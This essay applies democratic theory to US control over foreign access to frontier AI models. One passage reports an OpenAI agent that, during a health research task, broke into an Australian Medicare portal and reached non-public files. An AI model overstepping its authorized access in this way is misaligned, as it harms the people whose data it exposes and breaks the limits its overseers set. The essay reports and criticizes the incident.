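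Exemptions became unnecessary when the ban ended two weeks later, but Washington still decided case by case who got access. In July, American officials took over approving the lists of organizations that could use the most capable cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, although the White House described participation as voluntary. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

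Allies had uneven access to American models that autumn. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June and lost it within days. It got the model in September but could not use 5.1, a newer version that existed by then. The same month, the White House told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed this in October after lobbying by a British minister, according to press reports cited in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

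A formal partnership did emerge in November, but it was meant more to keep technology from rivals than to share models with partners. The United States wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. The United States and eight or nine partners (reports differ) then signed a declaration in San Francisco that set up working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

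So in December 2026 "trusted partner" still appears to have been a label that Washington could apply or remove, with no published criteria that a country could meet to earn it. Several European countries hedged by agreeing to found a joint frontier laboratory, which has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

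### Whether the order commanded foreigners

One defense of the June order is that it didn't command any foreigners. Lutnick wrote to an American company about its own product. On this view, refusing to sell people a model, like refusing to sell them bread, does not make a country their ruler.

The comparison is a little off, because Anthropic was willing to sell. The government acted more like a town council that forbids the baker to serve people from the next town. The council gives orders only to the baker, but it blocks a sale that both the baker and the neighbors want. The neighbors can reasonably ask the council to justify that, though they could not ask the same of a baker who preferred to close early.

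Still, denying someone access to something is different from claiming their obedience. The order required nothing of a designer in Lagos who lost access to Fable on June 12. She could switch to another model, and Nigeria could fund a competitor. Anthropic's foreign employees in California were more directly subject to the order because it restricted what they could do at work. The all-subjected principle, which holds that people should have a say in the rules that bind them, may therefore apply more clearly to those employees than to the designer.

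Export controls come closest to governing people abroad when they cover reexports. Lutnick's letter covered them, but only Anthropic received it, so only Anthropic had to apply for licenses. If Commerce put the same requirement into a general regulation, a software company in Munich that had built Fable into its product might need the US government's permission to serve a customer in Vienna. This would be a command to foreigners, and the objection Europeans made in 1982 would apply again.

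The weaker duty of non-interference is harder to judge. After June 26, some American organizations had Mythos 5 back and most foreign ones did not. Suppose an engineer at one of those American organizations had secretly let a friend in Bristol use the model for an evening to check a hospital's computers for flaws. The engineer would have broken American law. If the friend also did wrong, it might be only because sharing the model was dangerous. In that case the order gave her no further reason to refuse, and Washington had at most justified power over her.

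But she might have done wrong even if the check was harmless, because she helped someone break the law of a legitimate state in a matter within its territory. Most people would say the same if she had helped him cheat on his American taxes. So the United States has a modest claim that foreigners should not bribe or persuade people under its laws to break them. That claim doesn't oblige foreigners to stay with American suppliers or refrain from building a Mythos of their own.

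### What dependence changes

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said after the order that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight." Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Their point was that losing something you rely on is worse than never having had it. A country doesn't have to share its technology, but once it has, it shouldn't withdraw it while others depend on it.

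In June few people depended on Fable, which had been public for three days. Anthropic's older models still worked, and the European Commission had access to a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. The order would have done far more harm to a hospital network that had run on the same model for two years. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that withdrawal of access could threaten Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure. Users who depend on a model that much have a strong claim to notice, time to switch and exemptions for essential services, and giving them only ninety minutes would be indefensible without a real emergency.

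Dependence also gives the supplier leverage, and with enough leverage it can govern people without giving them orders. Suppose the American government offered to restore a model once the EU had weakened its AI law. Europeans would formally be free to refuse, but if their banks and power grids could not run without the model, they could hardly do so, and the American government would in effect be writing European law. The June order contained no such bargain, but the Commission was evidently alert to the possibility. When it was seeking access to Mythos in July, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

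Whether controlling foreigners' access to AI amounts to ruling them depends largely on what else they can use and what the controlling state asks in return. Denying access is close to an ordinary refusal to sell when there are several good suppliers, but the same statute approaches decisive control when there is only one.

### The best defense of the order

A state may guard dangerous technology made on its soil. Germany doesn't need foreigners' consent to refuse to sell them missiles, and few people think it should. International law even requires some vigilance. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If a model in California can write working attack code for anyone who gets around its safeguards, the American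 government has a reason to act to protect British hospitals as well as American ones.

The government may also have to act before it is sure. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, argues for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. A mistaken suspension deprives customers of a useful tool for eighteen days, but if the model is mistakenly left available, nobody can recall the attack code it has already written.

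This is a good argument for a short suspension, but it fits the actual order imperfectly. Officials left other models available that, according to Anthropic and the security experts, could do the same things. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers, the order would have let American criminals keep their access. The order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The protection could not last long. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that matched or beat Fable on at least one independent benchmark.

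Like Raz's account of authority, this argument doesn't depend on elections, so China's government could equally use it to justify keeping a dangerous model from leaving Shanghai. It also justifies only a state's control over its own technology, not a claim that people elsewhere must not develop the same thing.

### Who could challenge the order

Americans who disliked the order could challenge it through Congress and the courts. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority and evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a House hearing in July, an official told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to void the order,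 arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic had gone to court in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, and in August a judge called the measures against the company "illegal and baseless."

These remedies were limited. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law that courts ordinarily use to review government agencies, so Legion had a hard case to make. Lutnick lifted the order after talks with Anthropic, without a court or Congress forcing him to. But Americans could demand an answer from officials, and their representatives could change the law.

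People abroad had to rely mainly on their governments to persuade Washington. When the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied for an exemption in June, a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Britain did better in October, so persuasion sometimes works, but as a favor to a close ally. Countries with less to offer Washington can expect less. RUSI asked who assigns users to tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have, and foreigners had no answer to the last question.

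For the first two weeks, foreign users had an accidental advantage. Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart by nationality, so Americans lost the models too, and an American who complained to Congress was in effect also complaining for users in Lagos. The June 26 exemptions began to separate the two groups by giving Mythos back to American organizations first. If a company could verify nationality, only foreign users would lose access from the start, and American voters would have much less reason to object.

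## Whether everyone affected by AI is owed a vote

If foreigners' only recourse against a decision in Washington is persuasion, one remedy would be to give them a vote, but somebody would first have to decide whether Indonesians, for example, should vote on American AI policy. If only Americans vote on that, Indonesians can object that they had no say in their exclusion. If Indonesians vote too, whoever drew up the list of voters has already answered the question. An earlier vote on who should be on the list would raise the same problem, and so would any vote before that.

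Political theorists call the question of who is owed a vote the boundary problem. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, traces the name to Frederick Whelan, who in 1983 described the problem as "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically."

The boundary problem is also why the small share of humanity that voted for the US president proves very little. Donald Trump won 77.3 million votes in 2024, according to the Federal Election Commission's official count, and the United Nations puts the world's population that year at about 8.16 billion, so roughly 0.95% of humanity voted for him. Those voters were also about 23% of people living in the United States and 49.8% of those who cast a ballot. Which percentage matters depends on whom the election was supposed to represent, and people disagree about that.

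Any country's voters are a minority of humanity. If every American, including children, had voted for Trump, his voters would have been about 4% of the world's population. The voters of Oxford are a far smaller share, yet nobody doubts that they may elect a council to run the city's rubbish collection. A small share is an objection only if the decision belongs to all of humanity, and that has to be shown separately.

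One response is to let every country define its own electorate, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed. Robert Dahl pointed out that Britain would then count as a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives a better answer by separating democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as a just distribution of influence. The method can't determine who should use it, but people can use the ideal to judge that an electorate is too small without holding a vote. Theorists have mostly looked for that ideal in two principles, one about whom a decision affects and the other about whom it binds.

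### Everyone a decision might affect

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a 2024 collection on the subject, traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also passed on a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should take part in US elections because the results affect them so profoundly.

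Arrhenius makes the principle hard to dismiss with an example in which the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. It can test over Nevada, where the fallout will kill some Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry it into Mexico. The government holds a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If existing states are the right electorates, that was a flawless democratic decision, and a better one than choosing Nevada.

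In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the political philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle to its limit, restating an argument he first made in 2007. The argument starts from a circularity, since whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who the voters are. Suppose Congress could offer Brazilian hospitals a diagnostic model but never considers doing so. No decision has changed anything for Brazilians, so a rule that gave votes only to people affected by actual decisions would exclude them. Yet a Congress that Brazilians had helped elect might well have made the offer.

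Goodin's solution is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. For just about every decision, that is nearly everyone in the world. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. The natural result is one global democracy in which everybody may vote on everything.

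He doesn't expect this to happen and admits that trying for it might be undesirable, given how little people care about strangers. The claim about random votes is also doubtful, as Goodin partly concedes. People with no stake in American AI policy may still have strong feelings about America, and if several billion of them voted on those feelings, their votes would not cancel out.

A different objection is that the principle can't be used to decide where one electorate should end and another begin, which is what theorists wanted it for. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but argues that this reading makes the principle unusable for that purpose. It adds that if people's interests give them a right to take part, it is far from obvious that their rights should be equal, since their interests are unequal.

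### Weighing votes by what people stand to lose

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a philosopher and an economist, accept that implication. They argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for elections in which citizens have roughly equal stakes. Strong feelings about a decision don't count as stakes, so they don't entitle anyone to extra votes.

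In an invented example, the US government must decide whether to let a company release an AI model. Release would raise the well-being of each of 300 million citizens by 2 units and lower that of each of 7.9 billion outsiders by 0.1 units, perhaps through more online fraud. If everyone votes in their own interests, release is approved when only citizens vote and rejected when outsiders vote too. The citizens would gain 600 million units in total, and the outsiders would lose 790 million. If each outsider would lose only 0.05 units, their total loss would be 395 million, less than the citizens' gain, but a vote that included them would still reject release.

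| Who votes, and how | Cost of 0.1 each | Cost of 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone, with equal votes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone, weighted by stakes | Fails, 790 million to 600 million | Passes, 600 million to 395 million |

The first two rules give the same result in both columns because neither depends on how much anyone gains or loses. Citizens voting alone would approve the release even if it ruined everyone else. An equal vote of all humanity would block it even if each outsider lost only a thousandth of a unit, although the citizens' gains would then be about 76 times the outsiders' losses.

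The stake-weighted vote does respond to the size of the stakes, but somebody has to measure them. The result flips when the harm to each outsider is about 0.076 units, and no economist can measure the harm from a new AI model that finely. Whoever produces the estimate would in effect decide the vote, and an American agency and a Kenyan one would probably produce different estimates. Measuring in dollars would also understate the losses of the poor. Asking people how much they stand to lose would not solve the problem because they would exaggerate, as Goodin warns in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*.

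Weighting votes by stake would be unfair even if stakes could be measured perfectly. When people vote their interests, a stake-weighted vote approves whichever option produces the larger total benefit. Suppose most outsiders lose nothing from the release, but one million of them lose 500 units each, enough to ruin them. Their losses total 500 million units, so the release passes. The rule also gives each citizen in the original example twenty times the voting power of each outsider, which is odd for a principle meant to give outsiders a voice.

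Nobody can choose among these rules just by checking which gives the right answer, because people who disagree about the rule will usually disagree about the answer too. Someone who thinks the release should pass at 0.05 already assumes that large gains for some can outweigh small losses for many others.

Ordinary elections avoid much of this trouble because representatives decide on many matters, such as schools, roads and taxes, and a voter with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. Goodin uses this to defend equal votes in any body that handles a wide enough range of issues. A world assembly that dealt only with AI might not qualify, since citizens of the countries that build the models could have more at stake in nearly everything it decided.

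### Affected but not governed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it got into both public and non-public files. The company took months to tell the government. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show worries in Canberra. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response and said it had taken far too long to reveal the breach.

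The breach affected Australians without anyone governing them. No American official had given them an order or decided that an agent should enter the portal. The relevant American decision was how closely to make companies supervise their agents, and under the all-affected principle Australians should have had a say in it.

A vote would have done them little good, though, because Australia's population of about 27 million is a third of one percent of Goodin's global electorate. Australians needed OpenAI to supervise its agent better and to tell them promptly when something went wrong. Albanese complained about the failure to tell them promptly.

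This fits the view of the Oxford political theorist David Miller. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), he argues that people significantly affected by a decision can generally demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case in person, but they have a right to take part in deciding only in a narrower range of cases. A selection committee's choice matters a great deal to job applicants, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee.

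The weak point is enforcement, because due consideration offers little protection when the people who owe it face no consequences for withholding it. A selection committee usually answers to somebody who wants a fair process, but American regulators answer only to American voters, who may never hear about a breach in Australia.

But Australians had some recourse, because their parliament can regulate what foreign companies do in Australia. In a case like this, the all-affected principle seems most useful in the modest role that Fung and Gray call a "democratic tripwire." Harm to people who had no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, and the best remedy may be a duty to report incidents or pay compensation.

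### Everyone a decision binds

The all-subjected principle is narrower, since it gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. It looks like a good way to keep electorates close to their present size, but the political theorist Arash Abizadeh used it to reach a radical conclusion about immigration. The argument in Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, has two premises:

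1. A state must justify its use of coercion democratically to everyone it coerces.
2. A state that controls its borders coerces foreigners as well as citizens.
3. So it must justify its border controls democratically to foreigners as well.

Abizadeh takes democratic justification to require that people can actually take part, as free equals, in deciding how the state uses its power. It isn't enough to give them an argument they ought to accept. The second premise is about guards, fences and deportation, which physically stop people or threaten them with penalties. Most democrats will want to resist the first premise by reading "everyone" as "every citizen." Abizadeh replies that this defeats the premise's purpose, because drawing a line between members and outsiders is itself an exercise of power over the outsiders, and a theory that justifies power to those under it can't begin by leaving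 them out.

Other critics deny that people must be given a vote whenever they are coerced. The political philosopher Laura Valentini points out in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that if a stranger insists on entering her apartment, the police may keep him out without first giving him a vote. She takes this to show that coercion can be legitimate when it protects people's rights. An American could likewise argue that foreigners have no more right to use a Californian model than the stranger has to enter the apartment. That is plausible for one model among many, but much less plausible as a reason for preventing foreigners from building their own models, because that would interfere with what they do in their own countries.

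Goodin thinks the all-subjected principle is almost as expansive as the all-affected principle. States claim the right to punish some things that foreigners do abroad, such as planning terrorism, so their laws already formally bind nearly everyone. Miller answers that this subjection is only nominal, since few people outside the United States know about these laws or would ever break them. In his view, subjection entitles people to a vote when it shapes their lives by protecting some options and closing others.

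Miller also notes two ways to fix a mismatch between the people who make a rule and the people who must live under it. One is to let more people vote, and the other is to apply the rule to fewer people. He recommends the second for states that apply their criminal laws worldwide without a good reason of self-defense.

### The case for a bounded electorate

Song objects that both principles would undermine the democracy they are supposed to extend. Besides a vote, political equality requires that people have roughly equal chances to influence the result, which depend on money, time and information. It also requires enough solidarity for people to listen to each other and accept defeat. States can sometimes provide these conditions, partly by redistributing income and enforcing rights. A state's elected representatives also know in advance whose votes they will need.

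A global electorate would have little of this, and one vote among eight billion would have very little influence. Matching the electorate to each decision would be worse. Every question would need a new body of voters, and much of the politics would be about who belonged to it. Companies and governments might spend years arguing over whether Peruvians had enough at stake in a safety test to vote on it, and the model would be obsolete by the time they decided.

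These are good reasons for having many separate democracies, but they don't give any one democracy a right to decide for the rest. Even if the Americans who sent the fallout to Mexico had been well informed, equal and full of solidarity with each other, Mexicans would have had the same complaint. Song herself worries about imbalances of power between countries and is willing to use the two principles as supplements, for instance to support voting rights for foreign residents.

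The middle position assigns different decisions to different bodies. Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government, with limited powers, for decisions whose effects cross borders. Perry argues in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* that people should settle a body's membership, territory and range of topics together, since the right electorate depends on what the body may decide and where.

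Valentini doubts that any single rule can settle who is owed a vote. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum or the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, but she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. Britain could easily have included long-term European residents, who had moved there on terms the referendum threatened to change. Letting everyone affected vote for the American president would have been unworkable.

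Her explanation is based on her own feelings, and she admits that it is arguable whether Britain broke any implicit deal. Still, both of her reasons apply to AI. A foreign hospital that relies on an American model has a better claim to be heard before the US government changes the terms than a hospital that never used it. Consulting a few thousand such institutions would also be fairly easy, whereas holding a world election on every model release is not feasible.

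### How the claim grows with control

With domestic regulation, the all-subjected principle barely changes the national electorate, adding little more than foreign residents. An AI law may also affect people abroad if it is too lax, as happened to Australians, or so strict that it delays a useful medical tool. They are owed consideration and prompt warning of dangers, but it is hard to argue that they should vote on the law.

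Access control is harder to classify, because an order like the one in June 2026 commands the company and not its customers abroad. Abizadeh's argument could still apply, since a border also works by exclusion. But someone turned away at a border faces armed guards and may be fleeing for her life, while a designer who loses access to one of several models still has an adequate range of options. If the model is the only one of its kind, or if the rule still applies to the technology once it is abroad, the US government is shaping what people in other countries can do, and they have a good case for a formal role in setting the rule.

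The difference between the two principles disappears when one country has decisive control. Suppose the United States prevented any country from training a model above a certain size. A developer in Bangalore would be subjected to that limit even by Miller's strict test, because she would live under it for her whole career and the Indian parliament could not lift it.

Song's defense of bounded electorates does not support Washington's case. It depends on each state being able to secure its own people's rights, and India would have lost that ability on a matter that might affect its whole economy. Song also rejects a world state, partly because it could become a tool for one dominant power. A country with decisive control over advanced AI would already have that dominance, without even a global electorate to restrain it.

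Both of Miller's remedies would still be available. Washington could give up the power to set limits for India, or Indians could gain a share in setting them. Abizadeh's theory allows a middle option, in which citizens and foreigners jointly agree to leave a decision to one state. If the rest of the world agreed, on fair terms, to let the United States hold the most powerful AI systems, Americans alone could then elect the government that held them. But that government's authority over Indians would come from the agreement, and an American election could not replace it.

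## Whether rule by a well-meaning foreign democracy wrongs those it governs

People abroad may have a complaint even if they aren't owed a vote. Suppose the United States had decisive control of advanced AI and used it generously, so that Kenyans were healthier and richer than they would have been under any other arrangement. On Joseph Raz's account, which judges an authority by how well it serves people, they might have little to object to. Philosophers in the republican tradition think Kenyans would still have a serious objection, because their good fortune would last only as long as the US government's goodwill.

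### The kindly master

The republican tradition's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him or gives him an order, so he spends his days much as a free man would. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *What Is Republicanism?*, a 2024 interview with geopolitique.eu, that the Romans considered this man unfree simply because he had a master. The master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave has every reason to keep him in a good mood.

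Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) defines it as being subject to another's power to interfere intentionally in your choices without your permission or control. They might interfere by removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it, and you are dominated even if they never use the power.

A government that constantly interferes with people, for instance by taxing them every year, does not dominate them if they control the terms on which it acts. Pettit offers a "tough-luck test" for this. If the government builds a prison near your house, the test is whether you can put it down to bad luck or have reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind it. Even if a kind colonial government protects its subjects very well from each other, nothing protects them from the government, so they have no assurance that such a decision is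 just bad luck.

Applied to a steward of AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government dominates people if it can interfere in their basic choices and they have no control over how it does so.
2. A government that answers only to its own voters has that power over the people it governs abroad.
3. It wrongs those people if it keeps them in that position when it could give them some control.
4. So even a generous foreign democracy wrongs the people it governs, if it could give them some control and doesn't.

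The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that an unused power takes away much freedom. They think freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who is certain to stay kind leaves the slave with most of his options. This is a fair point about a master whose character everyone knows, but it is less persuasive about an elected government, because elections let voters replace the people in power. Foreigners who trust one president cannot influence who comes next, so the elections that protect Americans from bad government make American conduct harder for everyone else to predict.

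### From persons to peoples

Pettit argues that a country can have a master too. If a stronger state, a corporation or a body such as the World Bank can block or penalize a country's choices at will, that country's citizens no longer fully control their own government. If Washington withheld a model until the EU weakened its AI law, whichever party Europeans elected would face the same demand. A treaty is different, because a country that willingly signs one accepts the limits for itself.

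No country can be free to do everything, so Pettit limits the claim to choices that all countries could make at the same time. A country has no complaint when others stop it from attacking its neighbors or emptying a shared fishery. The same reasoning could support a limit on dangerous AI systems, provided the limit also bound the country that enforced it. If the United States forbade everyone else to train models above a certain size but kept training them itself, it would claim a freedom it denied to others.

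Pettit suggests judging dealings between countries by a "straight-talk test" of whether their representatives can speak frankly or some must adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant." By that test, the allies' response to the June 2026 order was mixed, since Emmanuel Macron criticized the order openly but also pleaded for access.

Republican political theorists disagree about which countries have a valid claim against outside domination. According to *The Domination of States*, Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people do. The article argues that dominating even an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because it takes away their basic power to shape their own institutions. On Pettit's view, Vietnam might have a weaker claim than India against control by Washington. But if the Vietnamese later won the right to elect their government, Washington would already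 be making some of that government's decisions.

Pettit and the political theorist Cécile Laborde also disagree about what can dominate. Pettit thinks only agents can, such as a person, a company or a state. According to Enroth (2012), in *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory*, Laborde also counts "systemic power structures," and she wants to curb the power of dominant states as well as end absolute poverty. Laborde (2013), in *Republicanism and Global Justice*, argues for reducing the global inequalities behind "capability-denying domination." On her view, the concentration of AI chips in one country could be a grievance before any official had threatened anyone. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith, in *A normative foundation for statism*, asks only that the global order keep states from dominating each other, not that it make their citizens equally well off.

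This suggests testing a steward of AI by whether the people exposed to its power can contest what it does and force a change, even when it doesn't want to listen. Giving those people a vote is one way to pass. A court whose rulings bound the steward might also be enough, as might a rival supplier good enough that people could switch to it. A sympathetic official who takes foreigners' calls would not be enough, because the next official might not take them.

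Passing the test doesn't necessarily require a world government either. *Free states for free citizens!?* describes how some republicans want international institutions that states control, while others favor more global decision-making, even a world federation. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, thinks both sides neglect an older republican belief that free institutions last only where citizens are public-spirited and patriotic, which favors keeping separate states.

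### British rule in India

From 1858 to 1947, a Parliament elected by British voters had the final say over the government of India. By the 1880s, India had about 250 million people, and they could not vote in British parliamentary elections.

John Stuart Mill defended this arrangement but was unusually frank about its faults. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years when Parliament took over its role in governing India, and three years later he published *Considerations on Representative Government*. In the chapter "Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State," he divided Britain's larger possessions into two groups. He thought settler colonies such as Canada and Australia were fit to govern themselves, and they largely did. He thought India was not yet fit, and that foreign rule there was "as legitimate as any other" if it did the most to help Indians advance. He called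 such rule a moral trust of the highest kind, and rulers who did not even aim to fulfill it "selfish usurpers."

Yet Mill thought the obvious way to run the trust, through a minister answerable to Parliament, was about the worst. He argued that a government is free only if it answers to the people it governs. One that answers to another country's people is a despotism, and he saw no guarantee that twenty million British despots would be better than one. He thought the British public knew and cared so little about India that it would notice neither good administration nor bad, and that when it did interfere, it would usually do so in the wrong place.

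Mill expected the British public to impose English ideas, such as by having government schools in India teach the Bible, and to side with English settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home. Even the public's sympathy for Indians would mostly benefit princes and landlords who had access to it, while the "silent myriads" got none. Mill concluded that making rulers answer to people other than those they govern is as likely to do harm as good.

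The history of India's cotton duties supports his view. In the 1870s, Lancashire mill owners objected that India's import duties on cloth protected new Indian mills, and the House of Commons called for repeal. In 1879 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, overruled most of his council to exempt some British cloth, and by 1882 the duties were gone. When the Indian government restored them in the 1890s because it needed the revenue, it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire would not be at a disadvantage. This happened while British democracy was working normally, because Lancashire elected members of Parliament and Bombay did not.

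Indians could object but could seldom force a change. Dadabhai Naoroji, who argued that British rule was draining India's wealth, won a seat in the House of Commons in 1892. But he represented Finsbury, in London, and his Indian supporters could do nothing when its voters voted him out three years later.

Mill did see one benefit in Parliament's oversight, which was that officials had to defend themselves in public, where a few listeners might know enough to judge them. The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, shows the limits of such scrutiny. The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying in August and attacked the government in October. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the famine as a child, credits the paper with helping to bring about large-scale relief, but by then people had been starving for months. Bengal had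 an elected provincial ministry, though only a minority could vote for it, and the British government decided how many ships could carry grain. Sen argues that governments that must face hungry voters and a free press do not let famines get so bad.

Mill's remedy was a permanent body of trained officials concerned only with India, which Parliament could inspect and overrule but not direct. He admitted that this was "a choice of imperfections." It would have shielded Indians from Lancashire without giving them any control. An independent American agency that managed AI for the world might be steadier than a president, but it would have the same defect, because Kenyans could not dismiss it.

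He was equally doubtful about giving colonists seats in an imperial parliament, because peoples so far apart do not debate as a single public. He asked how an Englishman would like his fate to depend on an assembly full of Canadians, South Africans and Australians, which was much like the position Indians were already in under a mostly English Parliament.

Later critics rejected Mill's assumption that India was not ready for self-government. The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argues that liberals like Mill treated unfamiliar societies as children, with Britain as the guardian who would decide when they had grown up. A guardian who profits from the child's estate has a reason to delay that decision. Karuna Mantena traces how, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, defenders of empire talked less about preparing Indians to govern themselves and more about protecting traditional societies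 that would supposedly collapse without British rule, a justification with no end date. Jennifer Pitts points out that earlier thinkers such as Adam Smith and Edmund Burke were much more critical of empire, so liberal principles did not have to lead to Mill's conclusion.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a people's lack of preparation must never be a pretext for delaying independence. No country voted against it, though Britain and the United States abstained. In *For they have sown non-domination…*, Rochel (2020) interprets the law of self-determination as a protection against domination. His interpretation covers the International Court of Justice's 2019 opinion that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. *States Are Not Basic Structures* (2019) stresses that colonial conquest still powerfully affects international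 affairs, although most formal colonial rule ended between the 1940s and the 1970s.

A country that held advanced AI in trust and promised to share control once other countries were "ready" would invite the same suspicion. The promise would be more credible if it set a date, or if someone other than the trustee decided when they were ready.

### One country's hand on the thermostat

India was conquered, but a country that controlled AI might never send a soldier abroad. Solar geoengineering is a closer comparison in this respect. Aircraft would spray tiny sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, explains that this could work within months and might be cheap enough for a medium-sized country. But it would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic,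 and it could disrupt rainfall, especially in Africa and Asia. If the spraying stopped while greenhouse gases were still high, temperatures would rise quickly. Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, thinks it is increasingly likely that one actor or a small coalition will start spraying.

Smith thinks it matters who does the spraying, because "it compounds domination if we allow dominators to speak for the dominated." Rich countries caused most of the warming and have more power than the countries it hurts most. If they sprayed "on behalf" of those countries, they would also be deciding what their victims wanted.

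Yet Smith doesn't condemn all unilateral action. He imagines Oceania, an island nation that sprays to save itself from the rising sea. He denies that this is self-defense, because much of the harm would fall on poor people elsewhere who burn fuel only to escape poverty. But he thinks a coalition of vulnerable states could justify spraying as a kind of revolution against an unjust order, even if it wrongly harmed innocent people.

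Others give more weight to results. Svoboda (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, explores whether spraying could reduce the injustice that greenhouse gas emissions cause, though without recommending it. If a cooler climate let a Bangladeshi farmer keep her land, she would escape an injustice no matter whose planes did the spraying. This doesn't refute Smith, because the spraying could save her from one injustice and still leave her subject to a power she can't control. But it does mean that domination has to be weighed against other wrongs. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith considers delegating the task under geopolitical rivalry as a second-best arrangement, because a legitimate global regime is unlikely.

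Nobody could opt out of decisive control of AI, just as nobody could opt out of the thermostat. Like the spraying, it might also be dangerous to stop abruptly once countries depended on it.

Controlling AI differs from cooling the planet in two important ways. A country that cools the planet can't limit the effect to its friends, but one that controls AI can grant or refuse access to each customer, which makes AI a better tool for rewarding obedience. AI is also easier to share. The planet can have only one average temperature, but several countries can run copies of a model or inspect the same data center.

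The other difference is cost. If small countries can afford to spray, they can threaten to do it themselves, and larger countries have to bargain with them. Few countries can threaten to build a frontier AI model, so most would have much less to bargain with.

### How far the defenses go

One defense of a powerful democracy is that every powerful state dominates others to some degree. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, Kenya may have to pay more to borrow dollars, yet nobody proposes abolishing the Federal Reserve. Pettit accepts that even the best existing states fall short of his ideal and that people may have to settle for coming close enough. His definition of domination also excludes much of this influence, because the Federal Reserve is not trying to interfere with Kenya's choices. Laborde's broader view might include it.

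This defense works as long as foreigners can adapt or go elsewhere. It works badly for decisive control, which could affect Kenya's medicine, army and economy at once. If domination comes in degrees, such control would be close to the most severe.

A defender can also say that domination by a constitutional democracy is milder than domination by a dictator, because courts, opposition parties and a free press expose abuses that a dictator could hide. The Statesman, for example, exposed abuses in Bengal. This is a real advantage, but foreigners benefit mainly when someone inside the country takes up their cause. Foreign citizens outside American territory also have no rights under the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 2020. Congress could make the defense much stronger by letting Kenyans and other foreign users challenge AI restrictions in American courts.

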